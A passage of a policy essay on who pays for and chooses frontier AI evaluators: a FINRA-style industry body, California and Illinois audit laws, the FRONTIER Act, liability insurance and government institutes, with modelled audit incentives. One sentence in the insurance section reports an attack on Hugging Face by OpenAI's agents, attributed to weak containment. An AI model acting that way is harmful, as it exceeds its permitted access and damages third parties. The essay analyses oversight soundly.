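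They worry about the conflict of interest seen at credit rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers they rate. They would keep all industry money out of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public, such as RAND, would conduct the evaluations. This would protect the most sensitive decision with only modest non-industry funding, because writing a standard needs far less computing power than testing models against it.

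They also warn of "composition drift" on the board. Public members can acquire new conflicts of interest, so the board can move towards the industry's view even if the number of public seats stays the same. For example, a professor might join with no ties to any developer and later accept computing power from one for her laboratory. Checking for conflicts only at appointment would miss this.

The objection about secrecy doesn't apply to FINRA, whose inspections of brokerages don't produce national security secrets. A test of an AI model might produce one, for example by showing exactly how the model could break into a power grid. The body would also have early access to every frontier developer's models, which would make it a very attractive target for spies. If intelligence agencies took charge of its findings, it could become their subsidiary without the usual legal protections. If it avoided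 sensitive subjects, the United States might learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary.

Nguyen and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of capabilities. They want the tiers set before the first test, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits. A small group with security clearance could tell the testers about threats without writing the tests. The arrangement seems sensible, but the public would get a rating without the evidence behind it, much as it got METR's conclusions about Anthropic without most of the supporting data.

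A rating can also go out of date because developers change their systems after testing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model on one day.

### Expertise, pay and speed

Supporters' best argument is that industry could afford to pay enough to attract people who can test frontier models, many of whom work for developers. The US government's testing centre gets $10 million a year and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). FINRA's operating revenue in 2024 was 162 times that amount.

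Tech Trenches replies that a public body could hire the same engineers with public money. That would require Congress to provide the money every year, and the centre's budget gives little reason to expect that it would. A levy on developers could raise more, but it would be acceptable only if they couldn't use it to influence results.

Hassabis also expected his approach to be fast. In July he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, with new tests perhaps every quarter. The government's recent improvisation strengthened his case. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to freeze its most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of technology regulation, preferred a self-regulatory body to direct government regulation.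 But the speed comes from starting without a legal requirement, so developers can decline to take part at first.

### Which safeguards would matter most

The body's independence would depend partly on whether developers must pay, how many board members represent the public, and whether the government approves the budget. Invented numbers help to compare these choices.

Suppose five developers each pay $40 million a year to fund the body's $200 million budget. If membership is voluntary, a developer whose model fails can leave. With a 10% chance of departure and four years of lost dues, the fee term of the earlier formula, p × n × F, gives the body an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 × $40 million, or $16 million. If the law compels every developer to pay, p is zero and so is the expected loss. The developers might still lobby together for a lower levy, but none could punish the body for a single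 result.

A compulsory levy would achieve little if developers could withhold their models from evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore tie funding to access in multi-year agreements. These would cover models that developers use only internally, which would close a gap in Hassabis's plan.

A bare majority of public members gives weak protection against industry control. On a board of eleven with six public members, the five industry members need only one more vote. If each public member has an independent 10% chance of siding with industry, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. With nine public members and two from industry, industry needs four more votes, and the chance of getting them is below 1%. The risk would be higher if several public members hoped to work for the same developers, because their votes would not be independent.

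Government approval of the budget could stop developers from underfunding the body through their allies on its board, if officials could raise the budget as well as cut it. The SEC already approves the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. But an administration could use the same power to punish the body for an unwelcome finding. The Associated Press reports that staff at the government's testing centre were recently asked to report informally to the White House, and critics fear that this could mute the centre's findings.

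The compulsory levy matters most of the three, because even a board full of public members would hesitate to offend developers that could leave. A large majority of public members on the board matters second most. Budget approval matters least, because it mainly transfers influence from developers to politicians. A budget fixed for several years would limit the influence of both.

### From federal oversight to a private plan

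Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others quickly supported the proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design it.

The White House plan then stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

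OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. AFP traces the idea to Hassabis in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies hoped to launch the body under that name by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would therefore copy FINRA but have no equivalent of the federal supervisor that can overrule FINRA.

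The planned authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. In September its working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself. If it didn't, developers could go on choosing and paying their own auditors, from a list controlled by an organisation they had founded. Nobody had explained how the authority would enforce its standards.

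Its membership was also undecided. 李 reports that the companies did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If she accepted, she would advise on standards that METR might have to meet.

Anthropic was meanwhile promoting its own draft bill. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to review each developer regularly, but the department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal judge, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Congress was considering several competing bills, and in late November the federal process was still voluntary, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

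## State licensing and audit laws in California and Illinois

Under licensing, a government would approve auditors, and each developer would hire one of them. California and Illinois each enacted part of this scheme in 2026. California will approve auditors, but hiring one will be optional for developers. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, though the state won't approve the auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are instead planning an authority that would certify auditors, and they want it to operate without government oversight.

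### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the full scheme "regulatory markets". The state sets safety outcomes and licenses private verifiers, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Suppose the state decided that no model should give an amateur substantial help with making a biological weapon. One verifier might hire biologists to question the model, while another might run thousands of automated tests. The verifiers would compete for developers' business, and each would have to convince the state that its method worked.

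The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of using private verifiers, summarises the case for them. The argument is that legislators and agencies understand AI models less well than the developers do, and that fixed rules soon fall behind the technology. Private verifiers work closer to it, and competition should push them to keep their standards current. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who supports a similar scheme, compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Most bills call such a verifier an "independent verification organisation", or IVO.

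### California's two laws

Early versions of California's SB 813 were much closer to this approach than later ones. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the successive versions, shows that the attorney general would originally have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped both provisions, as well as a later plan for the state to develop standards for assessing models. One version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed covered both assessments against an "advanced safety standard" and checks that a model complied with state law.

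California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by the start of 2028, criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO) and procedures for suspending or ending that status. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. An IVO could lose its status for reasons including misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

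The law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, but an audit can give a developer a modest advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court can consider that an auditor checked the model against a recognised standard, though this doesn't decide the case. Connecticut has kept more of the original idea. According to the Institute's essay, its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot, and their certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them.

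AB 1405, which became law on the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of a model's virology knowledge would probably fall outside this definition, so evaluators such as SecureBio may not need to register for most of their work.

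To register, an auditor mainly has to provide information, such as its accreditations and the standards it applies. It doesn't have to pass a competence test, and the state must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement. The rules after registration are stricter. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't take on an audit if it has a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. This would probably prevent Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because Accenture has a business deploying Claude. Auditors also can't check their own work, and anyone who had a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months can't work on its audit. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead.

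Legislators weakened one of these rules. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start job talks the day after it ends.

When an Assembly committee heard an earlier version of AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that business depends on. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and said that a registry without them would "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. Under the final text, auditors are to follow widely recognised standards where appropriate ones exist. The Chamber's objection still applies, since two registered auditors may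 be working to very different standards in 2029.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither California nor New York requires them. Under the Illinois law, each large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large.

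The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. The law lists the topics a framework must address, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, but the developer decides what to promise about each. If it promised one week of outside testing for biological risks and provided one week, it would pass that part of the audit even if a week was far too short. Under Hadfield's scheme, the state would have set the required outcome.

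The developer chooses the auditor without official approval, but the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models. Neither company may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term missing from the Act's definitions. The term surely covers shares, but a court might have to decide whether it covers a contract like Accenture's to deploy Claude. The developer may pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

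Illinois gives auditors a legal right to information, which most evaluators lack. The developer must give them all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It can require them to read these on its premises and can forbid them to take notes. The law doesn't mention interviews with staff or use of the model, though an auditor could argue that the general wording covers some of this. The section on whistleblowers also doesn't name auditors among the people to whom safety staff can safely report a danger. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees may want that protection before they talk to an auditor.

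State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask for the report itself, the developer can still give them a redacted version. It may redact for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed. The law gives officials no procedure for challenging a redaction. It also lets the developer impose confidentiality on the auditor, who may therefore be unable to object in public the way METR can at Anthropic.

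| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Auditors that want IVO status | Anyone who conducts a covered AI audit, from 2029 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Who approves auditors | Government Operations Agency, using criteria due by 2028 | The same agency registers them | Nobody |
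| Who chooses the auditor | The developer, if it wants one | The audited company | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer may, at market rates | The audited company may, at a reasonable rate | The developer may |
| Conflict rules | Independence from the assessed company; no fees that depend on results | No relationship likely to impair objectivity; limits on auditing one's own work and on job moves | No financial interest on either side; no fees that depend on results |
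| Access owed | None | None, but the report must describe gaps in access | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| Who receives the report | No rule for audit reports; the agency and legislature get a yearly report on the IVO's methods and funding | The audited company | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state |
| Penalties | Suspension or loss of IVO status | Removal from the registry; referral to the attorney general | For developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

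A first fine of $1 million under the Illinois law would be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company the law covers. A limited audit would cost less than that, by *Frontier AI Auditing*'s estimate, so a developer that cared only about money would probably buy one rather than risk the fine. The fine would give it no financial reason to buy a deeper audit costing several million dollars.

SB 315 also imposes a small levy on large developers, who must each pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. The money goes to the emergency management agency, not to auditors, but Illinois has shown that a state can make developers pay into a common fund. It could have collected the auditors' fees the same way and chosen the auditors itself.

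### What a licence changes

A licence can set a minimum level of competence, and it gives the state something to take away. So far, the formula p × n × (F + A) has measured what an evaluator expects to lose by reporting an adverse finding. A licence adds a cost to hiding one:

q × L

Here q is the chance that the state discovers the hidden finding and revokes the licence, and L is the profit the verifier would then lose.

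In the first invented example, a verifier expected to lose $3 million by reporting a finding. If its licence were worth $20 million, it would expect to lose more by hiding the finding only if q, the chance of losing the licence for doing so, were above 15%. If the state learned about hidden findings only after a disaster, q might be 1%, and the expected loss from hiding one would be just $200,000.

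The threat of revocation is even weaker under the state laws. In California, an organisation that loses IVO status can still sell evaluations, because the status is not required to sell them. Removal from the auditor registry would be a harsher penalty because it would end an auditor's covered work in the state. Illinois has created demand for auditors but issues no licence that it could revoke.

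### Competing by being lenient

A developer can still choose among licensed verifiers, and it may have good reason to prefer a lenient one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict verifier and a lenient one each charge $1 million. The strict one has a 40% chance of finding a serious fault and the lenient one 10%, and a finding costs the developer $10 million in delays and lost sales. The developer's expected cost is $5 million with the strict verifier ($1 million + 0.4 × $10 million) and $2 million with the lenient one. Even if the strict verifier charged nothing, the expected cost of hiring it would still be $4 million.

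A verifier can be lenient without anyone asking for a false report. It can test for fewer days, accept a developer's explanation without checking it, or call a fault minor when another verifier would call it serious. All of these can look like honest professional judgement.

For the same reason, the state would struggle to recognise a lenient verifier from its record. With these numbers, the strict verifier would find nothing serious in 60% of its audits. It would produce three clean reports in a row about 22% of the time (0.6³), so three clean reports are weak evidence of leniency. Six in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, but a verifier that audits three clients once a year each would need two years to produce six reports. Even then, the verifier might have had safer clients.

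A second audit of the same developer would be more informative. If another verifier found a serious fault that the first had ample opportunity to find, the state could compare their methods and working papers. ARI's plan to assign a second evaluator to each developer would make such comparisons routine. The state would also want to know which auditors a developer had considered, what each would have charged, and whether the developer had dismissed one before the report was finished.

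The new laws give officials little information for detecting lenient audits. Illinois gets redacted reports and doesn't require developers to disclose that they dismissed an auditor midway through an audit. IVOs in California must report their methods and relevant changes in their funding, but not their findings. Registered auditors in California must keep the evidence for their results for ten years, and the agency can request information from them after someone reports misconduct. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to notice leniency, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who report violations.

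### The objection from product testing

Manufacturers have long chosen and paid private laboratories such as UL, which tests electrical goods, and people still trust the results. The Institute's essay argues that this works because customers discipline the testers. People don't want to buy heaters that catch fire, so a mark that appeared on dangerous heaters would soon be worth little to the manufacturers that pay for it. But much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who are not customers.

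A bank that buys access to a model will care whether it leaks account data, and would come to distrust a verifier that missed such leaks. It has less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital may never have bought anything from the developer, so it can't punish a lenient verifier by taking its business elsewhere. The essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer's money would depend on the assessment.

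Customers care somewhat about such harms. A government might refuse to buy from a developer whose model had caused a disaster, and developers fear bad publicity. But this pressure comes mostly after the harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Supporters of licensing reply that verifiers would answer to the state as well as to their customers. Under Hadfield's scheme, governments would hold verifiers accountable for safety standards, so one that passed dangerous models could lose its whole business. Fathom (2026) welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers, and argued that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them. Waiting for a government agency to acquire the necessary expertise therefore has drawbacks too.

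This is a good argument for using private experts, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose among them. A state could license several verifiers and assign one to each developer, as a pooled fund would. The verifiers could still compete by improving their tests, with the state judging the results. Developers could no longer pick a verifier that already knew their systems, which could slow evaluations, but this drawback seems modest.

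The reply also assumes that the state would be willing to revoke a licence. If only three verifiers could handle frontier models, revoking one licence might leave some developers unable to get the legally required assessment. Officials might therefore issue only a warning, and the verifiers would know this.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which would combine a licence with a duty to hire, answers some of these objections. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced it with four other representatives on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

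The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two levels of duty, both based on the previous three years:

- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development would need a yearly compliance audit, on much the same terms as in Illinois. The developer would choose the auditor and could pay it.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

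The lower threshold would cover some companies that the Illinois law does not. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years would need a federal audit, but its revenue is too low for the Illinois law to apply.

The IVO's task is much closer to regulatory markets than the Illinois audit is, because the bill sets an outcome. Safeguards must be good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would give a lenient verifier wide discretion, since a verifier that expected the model to cure diseases could accept a risk that another would reject.

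A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and proposed an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

Officials would also see far more than in Illinois. An IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously at least every six months, so the developer couldn't edit the report first. It would have a right to records, systems and staff as well as documents, and would have to disclose any serious limits on its access. The developer could redact the public version, but the Under Secretary could review redactions that looked too broad. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check an earlier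 one, which is the best available test for leniency. The Government Accountability Office would tell Congress every year how many IVOs existed and how independent of the industry they were.

One provision, however, weakens the verifier's incentive to be careful. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was merely careless could lose its licence but not its assets. This immunity may be necessary to persuade small nonprofits to do the work, but it makes the verifier's caution depend heavily on the Under Secretary's oversight.

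Under the bill, the developer would choose its own IVO, since it "shall retain" one and nobody assigns one. The bill doesn't specify who would pay the IVO's fees, though the duty to retain one suggests that the developer would. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. Depending on how strict the official was, an organisation that got nearly all its income from developers might be refused a licence or might only have to disclose that funding.

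If it passed, the federal bill could block the Illinois audits before they began. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could no longer impose new substantive duties on developers in third-party auditing, and names Illinois's SB 315 as one of the laws this clause targets. SB 315 does let developers comply by following a federal law instead, but only if the state has approved that law and the federal audits are at least equivalent to its own.

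### The White House Accord

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 specifies much less. Its signatories pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the pledge doesn't specify who pays and names no one other than the company to choose. It also calls for only one of the two, though an auditor may never test the model and an evaluator may never see the company's records.

OpenAI's pilots would seem to fulfil the pledge, even though OpenAI chose all the evaluators itself. Anthropic's work with either METR, which was unpaid, or Accenture, which was paid, would also seem to fulfil it.

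## Insurers as the evaluator's client

A verifier that the developer hires and pays loses little money if it overlooks a danger. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others. The insurer, which would lose a lot of money if it overlooked a danger, would assess the developer's safety itself or hire an evaluator to do so. Weil thinks Congress could require this by amending the FRONTIER Act.

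### How compulsory insurance would work

The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, but it wouldn't have to judge which models were safe. Insurers would base the premium on what they can observe, such as a model's training compute, its evaluation results and how widely the developer deploys it. They would charge more where the risk was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate.

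Each policy would last a year and cover the whole company, including ordinary model updates. A new frontier training run, a decision to let others download a model, or capabilities beyond those already evaluated would lead to a new assessment. The insurer could also refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a fault.

The developer would still pay for the evaluation through its premium, but the insurer would choose the evaluator and could replace a careless one. The insurer would also have strong leverage in negotiating access, since a developer that nobody would insure couldn't operate legally. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He doesn't specify how much of the evaluator's own report the public would see.

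Insurers have paid for safety testing before. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned down. Car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, because they pay the claims for those crashes.

### What an evaluation is worth to an insurer

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover, and any serious incident would use up all of it. A safer developer has a 0.5% chance of such an incident each year, and a riskier one has a 2% chance. An insurer that can't tell which kind it is insuring, and thinks both equally likely, expects to pay $12.5 million a year in claims and would charge that amount, before adding its costs and profit.

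| Developer | Yearly chance of an incident | Expected claims | Insurer's average result at a $12.5m premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0.5% | $5m | Gains $7.5m |
| Riskier | 2% | $20m | Loses $7.5m |

Suppose a $3 million evaluation can tell the two apart. If the developer is the riskier kind, the insurer can raise the premium to $20 million or decline the business, avoiding a loss of $7.5 million. The chance of this is 50%, so the information is worth $3.75 million on average, or $750,000 more than the evaluation costs.

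Competition adds to the pressure on insurers to evaluate. A rival that paid for the evaluation could offer the safer developer a premium of $8 million, enough to cover the developer's expected claims and the evaluation, and leave the first insurer with the riskier clients. An insurer also gains more if the evaluation leads to a repair, since cutting a 2% risk to 0.5% saves $15 million a year in expected claims.

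If the evaluator is too lenient and reports that the riskier developer is safe, the insurer charges $5 million a year to cover a risk with an expected cost of $20 million. This expected loss of $15 million a year gives the insurer a good reason to choose a strict evaluator.

However, the insurer's interest in accuracy depends on how much cover it sells. With these probabilities, the information is worth 0.375% of the cover, so a $3 million evaluation pays for itself only if the cover exceeds $800 million. Publishing the assessment could also weaken the incentive, because a rival could read it and undercut the insurer that paid for it. Insurers could avoid this by sharing the cost of testing, as car insurers do.

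### What AI insurers do now

Existing AI policies are far smaller than $800 million. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) offer limits of $25 million or more per organisation, along with certification of the client's model. In the example, information about a client with $50 million of cover would be worth $187,500, less than the cost of a limited audit.

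Insurers do use cheaper tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up (Fortune, 2025), combines insurance with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. In February 2026 the voice company ElevenLabs became the first to get a policy based on this standard. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and insurers use the results to assess the risk. The policy covers mistakes such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. Whether an agent will make such mistakes is a much narrower question than whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

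Insurers selling conventional policies to AI companies now ask for records of bias testing, model cards (short documents that describe a model) and evaluation results. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich discusses how the company's answers can become warranties, which an insurer may use to deny a claim. This gives a company a reason to answer truthfully, but also to promise as little as possible.

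Many insurers are excluding AI from their policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some policies written for AI even exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. Such a clause could rule out most claims about a frontier model.

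Frontier developers have some insurance for harm to others through the usual general liability and cyber policies, and insurers are also selling them specialised AI cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a Financial Times report from October 2025, puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million. The article doesn't list the harms covered or mention any evaluation. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

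No known policy covers a frontier developer for catastrophic harm to third parties. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that insurers do not want to sell explicit cover of this kind. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

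### Losses beyond any insurer's capital

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. An AIUC report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports. An insurer with a $1 billion limit would pay the same for that disaster as for one a hundredth of the size, so it has no financial reason to ask its evaluator how far the damage could exceed its limit.

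Weil accepts this, writing that for extreme risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, so he wants public oversight of those risks to continue. He would also make all frontier developers pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe, much as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident, and have the government cover part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These measures would increase the money available to cover losses, but none of them could cover a loss like the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States.

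Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, would help prevent catastrophes too. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports this, because it involved weak containment and did limited damage. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because an insurer worried about lawsuits over chatbots' mistakes has little reason to pay for a test of virology knowledge.

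### Pricing without a record of losses

Nobody knows how often frontier models cause billion-dollar losses, and insurers would learn this very slowly from experience, because even ten years without an incident would hardly distinguish a riskier developer from a safer one. In the example, the riskier developer has an 82% chance of going ten years without an incident (0.98¹⁰), and the safer one has a 95% chance.

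Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any losses to study. They need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, and that price can be high when there is little evidence. Trout adds that by the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. He also points out that testing an AI model to its limits is much cheaper than testing a reactor that way.

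Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw on it to argue that insurers are unlikely to make AI developers safer. Trout agrees that cyber insurers struggled with a fast-changing risk, but says they have improved by scanning clients' systems continuously and requiring basic protections. He argues that even a crude premium based on the scale of deployment would discourage some reckless growth. But such a premium would not reward a developer for being more careful than a rival of the same size. An insurer would hire an evaluator to assess that difference in care.

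Evaluators would also have to estimate how likely a claim is, which they rarely do now. A test may show that a model can carry out a simulated cyberattack, for example, but the insurer needs the yearly chance that someone will sue over a real one. AIUC staff themselves write in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that sophisticated risk modelling for frontier systems is still missing.

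### One failure, thousands of claims

Insurers normally rely on their clients not all having accidents at once. But thousands of businesses use the same few frontier models, and one fault could harm many of them on the same day. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this concentration is the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They can't price the losses from a failure in a widely used model.

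Compulsory cover for developers could make this worse. Suppose an insurer sold a developer $1 billion of cover and also sold $1 million policies to 2,000 of the developer's customers. A single fault could then cost the insurer $3 billion. The insurer would value a good evaluation even more because it would bear more of the harm, but it might become insolvent if the evaluation was bad. An insurer that covered only developers would avoid this problem.

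### Competing for a few large clients

If one insurer covered all five developers in the earlier examples at equal premiums, losing one developer would cost it a fifth of its premium income. An insurer might therefore hire a lenient evaluator to justify a low premium, much as a licensed verifier might be lenient with a client. Weil answers that an insurer that charges too little pays for it in claims. This is true on average, but there is an 82% chance that ten years would pass without a claim, so the managers who set the premium could collect their bonuses and retire before the insurer paid anything.

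To avoid this competition, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, provided by one specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want the mutual's evaluators to be strict with the others. Trout now works for AIUC, which stands to gain if more AI companies buy insurance, though he completed the research before joining.

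A mutual would give developers joint control of the organisation that hires their evaluators. Trout argues that no single member could control its board. That would protect against one developer seeking special treatment, but all the members might still prefer not to pay for tests that could delay everyone's releases. If developers refused to form a mutual, he would have the government require insurers to provide cover through a shared company.

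Trout would also stop developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the developer would then own the evaluator's client. OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of the same Financial Times report.

### Making developers liable

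Liability insurance pays only when the developer is legally responsible. If victims in the earlier example could prove their case only one time in five, expected claims would fall to $1 million for the safer developer and $4 million for the riskier one. The information from the evaluation would then be worth $750,000, so the insurer would no longer spend $3 million on it.

Weak or unclear liability can also lead insurers to spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Trout writes that after some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client because the findings could become evidence of negligence. An insurer with similar worries might prefer that an AI evaluator put nothing in writing.

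Trout would make developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not anyone could prove negligence. His precedent is workers' compensation. After American states made employers clearly responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill for strict liability on similar grounds. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller companies.

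On 30 September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, Congress is unlikely to advance any of the competing AI proposals soon.

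## Government testing and government-funded evaluators in Britain and the United States

Governments can also pay for evaluations out of general taxation, so the developer has no fee to withhold. They can employ their own testers, or they can pay or authorise outside groups. Britain and the United States each have a government AI institute that tests advanced models, mainly with its own staff. In 2025 the American institute also authorised a company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf.

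### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million. The British government gave it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint, presumably to cover several years. On 24 October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over three years, that would raise the institute's budget by £40 million a year, or about 60%.

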